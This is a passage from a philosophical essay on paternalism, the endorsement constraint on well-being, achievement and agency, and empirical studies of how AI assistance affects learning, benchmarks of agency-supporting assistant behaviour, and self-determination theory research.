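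Kymlicka accepts that people can be wrong about what is valuable. He thinks they want lives that really are good, and so need the freedom and education to find out whether they have made a mistake. A better belief can improve a person's life only once it has become their own. This view answers the complaint that the endorsement constraint treats every opinion as equally sound, but it leaves open whether compulsion could sometimes help a person reach the better belief.

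### Approval that comes later

Dworkin accepted that coercion can sometimes improve a person's life if the person later endorses the result. Children whose parents force them to take piano lessons may come to agree that the lessons made their lives better, and he thought that in such cases they are right. But the compulsion must be brief and limited enough that a child who never comes to agree has not lost much, and the endorsement must be genuine, not produced by hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. He thought that threats of criminal punishment corrupt people's judgment, so even a sincere conversion under threat doesn't show that the threat improved the person's life.

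Without a condition on how endorsement comes about, a government could satisfy the endorsement constraint by applying more pressure. Suppose it fines Ines every week for not worshipping, until she finds it easier to believe than to resent the fines. The fines give her a motive to think well of worship that is unrelated to its merits. By contrast, a piano pupil who can now hear how a fugue fits together approves of the lessons because she has learned something about music.

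*Liberalism and Paternalism* argues that Dworkin limits this concession arbitrarily. It also points out that people hold many of their convictions without much reflection, and that the law inevitably helps shape those convictions. Someone who grew up where gambling was illegal may disapprove of it out of habit, just as someone who grew up beside a casino may approve of it out of habit, so it would be odd to call only the second attitude genuine.

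Dworkin's best answer is that genuineness depends on whether the pressure left the person able to consider an activity's merits and decide against it. If any pressure in an endorsement's history disqualified it, the piano pupil's endorsement of music would not count. This condition is sensible, but it can be met to different degrees, and it doesn't exclude every paternalistic law. Suppose a town closes its betting shops for a year, and a gambler looks back on the year with relief. He could say that he missed the shops without being punished for it, so his approval seems as genuine as the pupil's.

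His approval still doesn't prove the town was entitled to close the shops. Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, opposed using the criminal law to protect competent adults from choices that are voluntary enough. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, illustrates Feinberg's position with young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves. They know that older smokers tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, this likely regret is no reason for a ban, because people have authority now over what happens to them later. A ban might therefore wrong the young smokers even if it benefits them and they are later grateful for it.

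### Serious mistakes and changes of mind

The philosopher Martin Wilkinson rejects the endorsement constraint altogether. One of his objections is that the constraint either gives incredible answers when people make certain important mistakes about their lives, or is too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted.

The case of a proud racist shows how such a dilemma can arise. *Liberalism and Paternalism* suggests that a government might in principle suppress racist expression because the racists themselves would be better off without it. Suppose that hatred does make the racist's life worse. Dworkin could extend the constraint to bad things, so that nothing makes a life worse unless the person disapproves of it. But then hatred does not harm the racist, and servitude does not harm a contented slave. If he limits the constraint to good things, hatred can make a life worse even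 if the person does not disapprove of it. A law could then improve the racist's life by removing something bad, without requiring him to endorse anything new.

Dworkin could reply that such a law would probably fail. A man who keeps quiet for fear of arrest hates as much as before, and now resents the law as well. To lose the hatred, he would have to see what is wrong with it. This is a good reply about attitudes, which force can seldom change, but it is less convincing about activities. If gambling is ruining a man's marriage, closing the casino may stop the damage even if he never recognizes it as damage.

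Wilkinson also argues that the constraint gives no sensible answer when people change their minds. For example, Leila spends twenty years as a missionary, loses her faith at fifty and decides that the work was a waste. If only her attitude at the time matters, the missionary years could have benefited her, but then a pupil who hated her piano lessons and later came to value them gained nothing from them. If only the final attitude matters, a week of despair before death could cancel the good of a whole life. Dworkin could let endorsement at any time suffice, but then paternalists would need only a brief period of approval.

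Giving priority to the judgment that reflects the best understanding seems most promising. Leila's rejection of her past should count if she has learned that the mission harmed the people it was meant to help, but not if she is merely depressed. Both answers are plausible, but this test requires someone to decide which of Leila's judgments was better informed, and a paternalist can claim to be protecting a better judgment that she has yet to reach. A philosopher can use the test to assess a life from a distance, but it would be dangerous for an official to use it.

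### Integrity without freedom from interference

Wilkinson denies that integrity supports Dworkin's opposition to paternalism, even if it is as important as Dworkin thought. Integrity concerns the central features of a life, which a tax on sweet drinks doesn't affect for most people. Some people also have no integrity to lose. Petra, for example, believes that she should be finishing her thesis, but she spends every evening playing slot machines. If the arcade closes, she may come closer to living as she thinks she should.

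More worryingly, a government could produce integrity by taking alternatives away. If it bars a man from every occupation except farming, he may sincerely conclude that farming is the best life he can lead. He then seems to meet Dworkin's definition of integrity.

Dworkin can reply that integrity involves responding to one's circumstances "rightly judged". The farmer's circumstances include an injustice, so he may be making the best of the wrong challenge. Dworkin also denied that we can expect people to live better when others have "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized" their choices in advance. This is persuasive about the farmer, but Petra has lost only one option out of thousands, and one she wished she could resist. To object on her behalf, Dworkin would have to rely on the value of deciding for herself how to live, which goes beyond the endorsement constraint.

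### Forbidding the worst option

Hurka uses the same weakness in his 1995 article *Indirect Perfectionism*. As Sládeček reports the argument, Hurka ranks ten activities from best to worst. A law that makes everyone do the best one will force it on many people who don't endorse it, whereas one that forbids only the worst lets people choose whichever of the other nine they endorse.

Suppose that the worst activity is bad for people, with a value of −3, and that after the ban someone takes up the ninth, which is worth 0, and so is better off by 3. Nobody has to endorse the ban for this gain to occur, since it comes from avoiding something bad. Hurka adds that if the forbidden activity was merely worthless, the ban takes away nothing of value, because endorsing a worthless activity doesn't give it value. Dworkin can hardly object to this last step, since he also thought that endorsement alone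 isn't enough to give an activity value.

Sládeček replies that people who lose a trivial activity also lose the pleasure they took in it, and will resent the loss. This is right, but it shows only that an activity people enjoy is seldom worth exactly nothing. He also argues that evil choices, such as making others suffer, were never options that a person could legitimately endorse, so liberals need not defend them. But a law against making others suffer protects other people, so it is not paternalistic. Hurka's argument is about activities that are bad for the person who does them, and it still has force in those cases.

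The better reply concerns the ranking of activities. Hurka uses the example of people who want to ban homosexuality and consider it evil, not just inferior to heterosexuality. Sládeček objects that this is a belief of particular groups, which a state may not treat as established. If supporters of the Georgia law were mistaken, the law threatened relationships that were among the best things in people's lives and that those people wholeheartedly endorsed. A government that follows Hurka's method exactly will still do this kind of damage if it ranks activities badly. But distrust of governments is a separate argument from the endorsement constraint, since someone who holds the additive view can distrust them just as much.

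In another of Hurka's cases, the person already endorses the better activity. A philosopher believes he should read philosophy but gives in to a strong desire to watch television. His wife forces or tricks him into reading, and he may be grateful afterward. Sládeček says that he might accept this from his wife but not from police officers who came to the apartment to switch off the television. Most people will agree, but the difference lies in who has the standing to interfere. If the reading does him good when his wife insists on it, it could do him much the same good when the police do.

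### Coercion that increases endorsement

Arneson uses the constraint against Dworkin more directly. In the argument that Sládeček discusses, a woman drifts from one set of goals to another without really affirming any of them. Coercion might push her toward a way of life that she comes to value as the best for her. If nothing benefits people unless they endorse it, a life without wholehearted endorsement is poor, so the constraint seems to give a reason to coerce her.

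Sládeček answers that the woman may have thought well of drifting when she was young and single, and may still think well of it after settling down with a family. In that case, the push would have replaced one endorsed life with another. He adds that people can value difficult achievements more than sitting on the couch with a beer without agreeing that anyone may stop them from sitting there. Both points are sound, but the second is about consent, and Arneson's claim is about benefit. Dworkin would do better to ask how strong the push must be. If only threats keep the woman to her new way of life, her eventual approval may not be genuine, and if a mild push is enough, encouragement might have worked too.

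This sort of encouragement is compatible with the endorsement constraint. A council can build running paths before anyone has asked for them, and residents who prefer to watch reality shows can still do so. A state can subsidize opera tickets so that more people can find out whether they like opera. Sládeček points out that people may approve of such spending without wanting the result for themselves, as when they support preserving historic buildings they never intend to visit.

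Dworkin objects to such subsidies mainly because of his theory of equality. Clayton gives the example of a government that believes a humanist life is better than a religious one and gives public money to humanist societies. Nobody has to join, so each person's integrity is safe. But religious believers are left with a distribution that devotes more resources to other people's goals and fewer to their own. Whether this is unfair depends on what citizens owe one another, and the endorsement constraint does not settle that.

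### Preventing harm and keeping options open

The constraint also applies only to constituents of well-being, not to the means of getting them. A motorcyclist who thinks helmets are for cowards can benefit from wearing one without endorsing it, because it helps her keep her memory, her balance and her job, all of which she does endorse. Laws about seat belts and dangerous medicines mostly protect goods that people already endorse in this way. They may be objectionable for other reasons, but they can benefit people who dislike them.

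Much the same is true of laws that protect a person's ability to endorse something later. Suppose a sixteen-year-old wants to sign a contract that binds him to a religious order for life. A law that makes him wait until he is twenty-one does not impose a different life on him, since he can still join then if he wants to, with a better idea of what he is giving up. The endorsement constraint gives no reason to think that the delay cannot benefit him, and a person who cares about genuine endorsement may even favor it.

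It is also odd to rest the whole case against compulsory worship on its failure to benefit people. Suppose a government found weekly classes that turned nine in ten atheists into thoughtful believers without harming their critical faculties. By Dworkin's test, their endorsement might well be genuine. Yet most people who object to forcing Ines into church would also object to forcing her into those classes, regardless of the success rate.

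### Respect without a theory of well-being

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius explain this objection without relying on any theory about what benefits people. In *Well-Being Policy*, published in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association* in 2015, they assume that at least some policies to promote well-being are legitimate and ask which conception of it governments should use. Under their answer, pragmatic subjectivism, policymakers should promote what the people affected see as good for themselves, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for those who agree with Aristotle. They argue that respect for persons requires policymakers not to presume that any theory of well-being, subjectivist or objectivist, is correct.

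Haybron and Tiberius want governments to promote people's "personal welfare values", the values that people regard as bearing on their own well-being, rather than satisfy every preference. A town council that wanted to improve residents' lives would ask what they care about, and would give a passing wish for a bigger fireworks display less weight than their concern for their families.

Ines's case shows how this differs from Dworkin's argument. A pragmatic subjectivist can admit that worship might benefit her even though she rejects it, and still hold that the government should not promote it as a benefit to her, because she doesn't see it as one. This argument for restraint therefore holds even if the additive view is true or the classes would have converted her. It would also appeal to people who think that politics should not depend on a disputed ethical theory. In *Liberal Equality*,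 Clayton (2013) raises the related worry that basing political morality on an account of living well, as Dworkin did, threatens citizens' political autonomy.

Appeals to respect also face difficulties. Dworkin later based his liberalism on an account of dignity, and *Does Dignity Help in Thinking about Paternalism?* argues that this account is too undeveloped to show when it is wrong, all things considered, for one adult to interfere with another for that person's good. Pragmatic subjectivism is more definite because it addresses the narrower question of what standard of well-being officials should use. It does not by itself determine when they may use force.

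Arneson argues that no right against paternalism can be absolute. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice both interfere with people for their own good, but the seat-belt law hardly affects their control over their lives, while the theocracy removes most of it. When an interference is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous, Arneson thinks that refusing to interfere on principle is fanaticism. A defender of respect can accept this about seat belts and still oppose compulsory worship, which interferes with a person's deepest convictions. She would then have to weigh how much control a law takes from people against how much it protects them, a judgment that Dworkin's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

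## Goods that depend on a person's own agency

A person can fully endorse a good that no one else can give her. Suppose a teacher moves a pupil's fingers over the piano keys. The pupil may love the piece and be glad of the help, so nobody is imposing anything on her, but she still hasn't played the piece herself.

As Woodard explains, Raz thinks that reaching a goal does not make people better off if it happened without their own efforts. Suppose Marta has campaigned for three years to get a derelict garden restored, and the council restores it while she is abroad, for reasons unrelated to her campaign. A desire theorist would say that she is better off because she has what she wanted, while Raz would say that she has not succeeded at anything.

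Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, argues that this condition is too strict for well-being in general. Someone may stumble on important wisdom, or fall into a rewarding relationship, without ever having made it a goal, and Hooker thinks they are better off for it. Raz partly anticipated this objection. In a passage Hooker quotes, he allows that people need not have chosen a relationship, provided they control how they conduct themselves in it. This covers a friendship that begins by accident, since the friends still have to treat each other well afterward, but not a piece of wisdom overheard on a train. It therefore seems better to apply the condition only to particular goods, such as achievement. Hooker lists achievement as one good among several and points out that even important knowledge is not an achievement if the person never pursued it.

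### What makes something an achievement

Bradford (2016), summarizing her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. She requires difficulty and competence because an acorn's growth into an oak is also a process that ends in a product.

Difficulty depends on the person. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement for a climber but hardly one for a helicopter passenger. The product of an achievement need not be valuable. Being on top of a mountain, for example, is worth nothing in itself.

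The competence requirement excludes people who work very hard but are hopelessly confused about what they are doing. It also excludes lottery winners. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) notes that winning a lottery is exceptionally difficult but takes no skill. Bradford does not require a reliable method, because the development of penicillin involved a good deal of luck and the people responsible still deserve credit for it.

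Her explanation of why achievement is good also suggests why nobody can give another person an achievement. She thinks it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities, including reason and the will. Competent activity exercises reason, and difficult activity exercises the will. If a ghostwriter struggles for a year with Marta's memoir, the ghostwriter, rather than Marta, exercises these capacities in writing it.

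Bradford's account has the awkward result that scrubbing clothes on a washboard counts as a valuable achievement. She accepts this, but says that most of us have more valuable achievements to pursue. She also observes that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. A joint-necessity theorist can add that scrubbing doesn't benefit someone who hates every minute of it. Bradford's definition of achievement includes no such condition. By her definition, the mathematician who proved a deep theorem only for the salary has an achievement, and the enthusiastic piano pupil does not. A hybrid theorist who values achievement therefore needs to require both agency and engagement, unless engaging with a good simply means pursuing it, as it does for Raz.

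### Which goods other people can supply

We can test whether a good depends on a person's own agency by imagining that someone else does all the work and asking what the person would lose. A patient loses nothing when an anesthetist relieves their pain while they lie still. A repaired roof is only a means to staying dry, and it keeps the rain out whoever repaired it. But a person has no achievement if someone else did all the work.

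Understanding is nearly as hard to transfer. A friend can tell Marta when the train leaves, and she then knows it as well as he does. If he shows her a proof in geometry, she still has to see for herself why each step holds. The abstract of the philosophy paper *Autonomous Progressive Activity* attributes some of the value of achievement and knowledge to a kind of activity closely connected with both. If that is right, someone who is simply told an answer gains knowledge but misses part of what is usually good about having it.

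A single job can involve goods of both kinds. A retired teacher who is learning carpentry loses something if a roofer repairs her roof, but her neighbor, who is afraid of heights and has no interest in carpentry, seems to lose nothing by hiring one. Joint-necessity theories easily explain the difference, because the neighbor would not have cared about the achievement of repairing the roof herself. Wall and Sobel would have to say that the neighbor misses a small benefit, since they think goods can benefit people who don't love them.

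### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation threatens to deprive people of achievements at work. They begin with the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one.

Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by the value of the output, the person's causal contribution, how much the commitment demanded of the person and how voluntary it was. They weigh these together, so something can still be an achievement if it scores low on one. If Mozart composed an opera with little effort, it could still be a great achievement. This case is harder to explain for Bradford, who thinks that achievements must be difficult.

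A worker replaced by a machine loses any achievements that came with the job. People who share their work with machines may lose some too. An engineer who designs a car for robots to build keeps the creative part. A mechanic who maintains the robots is more like a musician's road crew, doing necessary work for someone else's performance. A warehouse worker who walks a route planned by an algorithm makes hardly any decisions. Danaher and Nyholm think that the mechanic and the warehouse worker do less valuable tasks than they might have, and are less connected to the final product. Even designers can lose something. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, built the system but did not work out its moves.

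Lee's retirement doesn't fit this argument very well. He won his eighteen world titles without AlphaGo, and they are as much his own work as they were before 2016. Climbing Everest is still an achievement even if a helicopter is quicker. Lee lost the goal of being the best player, human or machine, and apparently much of his interest in the game. A hybrid theorist can take this loss seriously, because further wins would have meant little to him even if they had still been achievements.

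Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people can respond to the achievement gap by moving their efforts to other goals, and say that hobbies, sports, art and family projects may be the ultimate solution. But they worry that automation could open similar gaps there. This worry seems weaker for hobbies, because an employer can make a warehouse worker follow an algorithm, while people who bake at home are free to keep doing it themselves.

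*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that achievement gaps may appear, from a strong version, that automation may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. Software development offers some evidence for the weak version. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) describes a survey in which programmers reported reading documentation less often when using AI, and learning fewer programming languages or learning new ones more superficially. They also reported getting better at planning the structure of software and directing AI agents.

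Directing AI agents may give programmers as much achievement in total as writing code did, but the change could still be bad for a particular programmer. Someone who loved the details of a programming language can't decide to love directing agents just because it now offers more opportunities for achievement. On a joint-necessity theory, her new achievements will do her no good until she cares about them.

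### Three ways to use AI for a wedding speech

Workers often have little say in how they use a machine, but people usually have more choice in private life. Suppose Amir is giving a speech at his sister Noor's wedding. He isn't a confident writer, but he has a free weekend and wants the speech to be good.

He could give an AI system two anecdotes and have a polished six-minute speech almost at once. The guests may laugh more than they would have at anything he wrote, and their pleasure is real whoever wrote the jokes. By Bradford's standard, though, the composition is not his achievement, because it wasn't difficult for him and he contributed little of the competence. Delivering the speech might be an achievement if public speaking terrifies him. If he is pleased when an uncle praises his wit, his pleasure has the same fault as Tessa's delight in the solo she played out of tune, because he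 is enjoying an accomplishment that doesn't exist.

Amir could instead write a draft and have the AI edit it. The AI cuts the speech from eleven minutes to six, moves the best story to the end and corrects the grammar. The stories are still Amir's, and he still judged which of them show what Noor is like. How much of the achievement remains his depends on how much the AI changes. If it replaces all his jokes, he might as well have asked it to write the speech. No sharp line marks where this happens, but the same is true with human editors, and nobody thinks that a novelist with a good editor has achieved nothing.

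If the AI coaches Amir, it writes none of the speech. It might ask what Noor did when he failed his exams, or tell him that the middle drags and let him work out why. The speech takes him most of the weekend and may be worse than the AI's version. But he has written it himself, he will probably find the next one easier, and he may have understood something about his sister that he had never put into words.

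This doesn't mean Amir should always choose coaching. If his baby is ill and the wedding is tomorrow, he has more important things to do. Danaher and Nyholm also deny that people earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Much depends on his goal. If he mainly wants the guests to have fun, the AI's speech will do. But if he wants to tell Noor what she has meant to him, he has to work out what that is, and it's hard to see how the AI could do that for him.

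### Trials of learning with AI

Researchers can test whether coaching preserves skills better than finished answers do. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared ways of practicing mathematics. The trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a high school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four ninety-minute sessions, some students practiced with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, a version of GPT-4 with safeguards that made it give hints rather than answers.

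During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only textbooks and notes, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook group, so the tutor avoided most of the harm but left them no better at mathematics, despite their higher practice scores.

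Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning a skill they might need at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions for the assistant.

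Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | Number | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
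| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so perhaps the more curious ones both asked better questions and learned more. Still, the two people with the highest average let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. A person can gain understanding from an answer that someone else produced. Achievement is different, because Amir could study the AI's speech until he understood every line and would still not have written it.

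*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that looked more closely at people's own effort. In it, 124 adults solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, some participants could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, for a small deduction of points. The researchers compared people's speeds in the phases before and after, when nobody had help. People who never had the button improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those who lost more points per request and 1.32 for those who lost fewer. The difference between 1.95 and 1.32 is only suggestive. A clearer result was that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers took this and initial ability into account, the number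 of requests made no difference.

Other trials have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which AI help with mathematics and reading made people less persistent and worse at working alone later. But in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 participants, help from ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17% in mathematics, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that people in experiments repeatedly perform better with AI but show unchanged or reduced ability without it, and that the outcome varies substantially with how the interaction is designed.

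These trials measured skill, and losing a skill doesn't necessarily make someone worse off. Shen and Tamkin also asked about enjoyment, and both groups reported enjoying the task a lot, though the people without AI thought they had learned more. A hedonist would therefore see little difference in the two groups' well-being during the task. An objective-list theorist who values knowledge would say that the people without AI gained more of it. On a joint-necessity theory, the answer depends on whether they cared about understanding Trio, and people working for a flat fee of $150 may have cared only about finishing. In early pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people asked to work without AI used it anyway.

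Interviews give a better idea of what people miss. Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought learning through AI tended to be shallower. One said, "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well." This developer seems to doubt whether the success is their own, which on Raz's theory is a doubt about whether it benefits them. A small set of interviews can't show how common such doubts are, or whether they fade as people get used to a new way of working.

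### Testing whether assistants support agency

Many people never choose between an AI that coaches and one that answers, and accept whatever the assistant does by default. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for six kinds of behavior that they think support human agency. They use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to deliberately shape their own future by acting in the world.

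For each behavior, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated 3,000 possible user messages and rated their quality. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters by similarity and took one message from each. OpenAI's o3 then scored every answer out of ten, deducting points for particular faults. The average scores across all 25 models were fairly low.

| Behavior | What a good answer does | Average score |
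| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
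| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's boyfriend | 33.0% |

In one test of encouraging learning, a statistics student asks for guidance, but not a direct explanation, on why a measure of how well a statistical model fits keeps falling as more variables are added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment, asked guiding questions and scored ten. Claude 3 Haiku explained everything and scored zero. Most models behaved more like Haiku, typically explaining in detail and then stating the answer. These users had asked for coaching, so the models failed to follow their instructions and also gave them less chance to learn.

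The tests of value manipulation measure something further from well-being. In these tests, the user cares a great deal about something arbitrary, such as palindromes, and has to choose between that and a conventional benefit such as money. A model scores well if it helps the user act on the unusual value, which is similar to helping the grass counter count more grass. Tiberius could approve if the value fits with the rest of what the user cares about, but Kagan would doubt that this sort of help does the user any good. Supporting people's agency therefore does not always benefit them.

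Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people mark 900 of the answers. The marks from o3 agreed moderately with the human average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), and more closely than the typical person's marks agreed with the average of the others (0.32). The tests are limited because each consists of a single message and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models sometimes scored lower. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against trying to maximize the scores, partly because people disagree about what supports agency.

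### Agents that act for people

After an assistant answers a question, the user usually still has to act on the answer, but a personal agent can do that too. Sturgeon and colleagues mention two early examples. In 2024, Anthropic introduced computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. In 2025, OpenAI followed with Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders on websites.

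Much of what people delegate to an agent will be like the roof repair. Hardly anyone's life goes worse because they didn't compare insurance quotes themselves, and they could spend the time saved on something they care about. But delegating can also keep people from learning skills. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn even less from agents than from a chat assistant, because writing a question makes people think about the task, and an agent may not need them to ask one.

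Email to friends is harder to classify. If an AI agent notices a birthday and sends a warm message, the friend may be delighted, and that pleasure is a real benefit. But if the user never thought about the friend that day, it is hard to count the message as part of keeping up the friendship.

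## Self-determination theory and the evidence on endorsed goals

Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on whether people's lives go better when they act for reasons they accept as their own, which the trials of learning with AI did not measure. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, guided much of this research.

In self-determination theory, Deci and Ryan hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the need to act willingly, in line with one's own goals and values. Competence is the need to feel capable of getting the results one wants, and relatedness is the need to feel close to other people. Deci and Ryan claim that people thrive when they satisfy these needs and suffer when the needs are frustrated, whatever their culture and whether or not they care about the needs.

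Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) explain in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* that people can willingly depend on others and can also feel pressured into being independent. A teenager who follows her father's advice because she trusts him is acting autonomously, while one whose parents insist that she make her own decisions may not be.

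Deci and Ryan also arrange motives on a scale from controlled to autonomous. A piano pupil could have any of them.

| Motive | Why she practices |
| --- | --- |
| External pressure | Her parents will take her phone away if she doesn't |
| Introjection | She would feel guilty if she didn't |
| Identification | She thinks that learning music is worth the effort |
| Integration | Music fits with her other values and her idea of who she is |
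| Intrinsic motivation | She enjoys playing |

Only the pupil in the last row plays for the sake of playing. The others practice to get or avoid something else, but Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, say that the most autonomous of these motives have effects similar to those of enjoyment. They also cite Deci and colleagues' meta-analysis of 128 studies, which found that rewards for taking part in a task, finishing it or doing it well reduced people's intrinsic motivation, while positive feedback increased their interest. The finding about rewards gives some support to Dworkin's suspicion of pressure, though a reward for finishing a task differs greatly from a fine for not worshipping.

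### How closely the theory resembles a hybrid

Self-determination theory has a fixed list of needs, one of which is to endorse what one does. Identification, as the theory uses the term, is very close to endorsement in Dworkin's sense and to what Raibley means by identifying with a desire. Research on the theory may therefore seem to test hybrid theories.

The resemblance is only partial. Deci and Ryan do not claim that competence or relatedness is worthless to a person who lacks autonomy, so theirs is not a joint-necessity theory. It also doesn't require activities to be worth doing. The man who counts blades of grass does so willingly and is presumably very good at it, so he seems to satisfy his needs for autonomy and competence, and he could satisfy his need for relatedness by having dinner with friends.

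These needs are also needs for certain experiences. Chen and colleagues write of feeling effective, volitional and related to others. A man whose family secretly despises him can feel as close to them as anyone does to their family, and he would get full marks on a questionnaire about relatedness. An objective-list theorist who thinks friendship is good for people usually means the friendship itself rather than the feeling of closeness.

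### People who do not value the needs

If nothing benefits people unless they value it, satisfying a need should do more for people who value that need. Chen and colleagues tested this with two surveys, looking for a statistical interaction between how far people satisfied a need and how much they valued or wanted it. The product rule consists only of such an interaction, the mixed rule includes one as its bonus term, 0.25EG, and the sum rule has none.

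In the first survey, 324 Chinese high-school students and 359 Belgian psychology students rated how far they satisfied each need and how important it was to them. Chen and colleagues measured well-being by self-esteem and a lack of depressive symptoms. Satisfaction of autonomy and competence each predicted well-being, with standardized coefficients of 0.36 and 0.41. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on well-being, if they were alike in the other needs. Relatedness added almost nothing (0.04). The interactions between satisfaction and importance were tiny (0.01, 0.05 and −0.02), and none was statistically significant.

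The second survey covered 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Chen and colleagues used half of them to develop a new questionnaire and the other half to test their hypotheses. All three needs predicted vitality, and autonomy and relatedness predicted satisfaction with life. The results were similar in all four countries, even after allowing for health and money. This time the students rated how much they wanted each need to be satisfied, and the interactions between desire and satisfaction were again close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that people benefit from having the needs satisfied even if they don't value or desire it.

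There are two reasons to doubt that the surveys show this. In the first survey, the average importance rating for each need was between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 5, so few students can have thought the needs unimportant. In the second, the ratings of desire varied more, but the students were rating how much they would like certain *changes*, such as feeling more liked and accepted by people they care about. A student with devoted friends could report no desire for this change because she already had what she wanted, so a low rating is poor evidence of indifference. Students whose needs were satisfied did in fact report less desire.

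Even a student who truly did not value closeness would not be much like Ira, who kept up friendships that gave him nothing. One relatedness statement in the second survey was "I experience a warm feeling with the people I spend time with." Ira would have disagreed with it. A student who agrees already has the positive feeling that Fanciullo's constraint requires, and probably meets Hawkins's too. The results can therefore count only against versions of the resonance constraint that require people to value or want what benefits them.

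A better example, which Chen and colleagues mention, is people with a dismissive avoidant attachment style. They say that close relationships matter little to them, yet an earlier study found that they benefit from feeling accepted. They resemble the misanthrope who brightens whenever visitors arrive, so the finding is a problem for Dworkin but not for Fanciullo or Hawkins.

Other researchers have found interactions when they measured the strength of people's motives indirectly. In work that Chen and colleagues discuss, people with a strong achievement motive benefited more from feeling competent in a particular activity, for example by experiencing more flow during a sports course. People with a weaker motive also benefited, but less. This pattern fits the mixed rule better than either simpler rule, although it did not appear for general well-being.

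### Goals that people accept as their own

While Chen and colleagues studied needs that everyone is supposed to share, Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, studied the goals that individuals set for themselves. They called a goal self-concordant if it fits the person's developing interests and core values. In three longitudinal data sets, they found that people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, and so were more likely to reach them. People also gained more well-being from reaching these goals than from reaching others, and the satisfaction of their needs accounted for the gain.

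*Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes a group of 169 American students who each listed, at the start of a semester, ten things they were typically trying to do in daily life. They rated four reasons for pursuing each goal, which correspond to external pressure, introjection, identification and intrinsic motivation. Adding the two autonomous ratings and subtracting the two controlled ones gives a score for self-concordance. Three times during the semester, the students rated from 1 to 9 how well they were doing at each goal. A second group of 73 students did something similar with three goals each.

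Suppose two students want to get into medical school. One is fascinated by medicine and the other is afraid of disappointing her mother. Sheldon and Elliot's results suggest that if both are admitted, the first will gain more. This supports the view, which Hurka accepts, that endorsement adds to the value of a success. Dworkin's constitutive view would imply that the second student gains nothing, but the results do not show this.

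We also don't know which kind of engagement makes the difference. A student can get a high score because she thinks a goal is important, because she enjoys pursuing it, or both. Because the score combines the two, we can't use it to test Dworkin's view that a favorable judgment is necessary.

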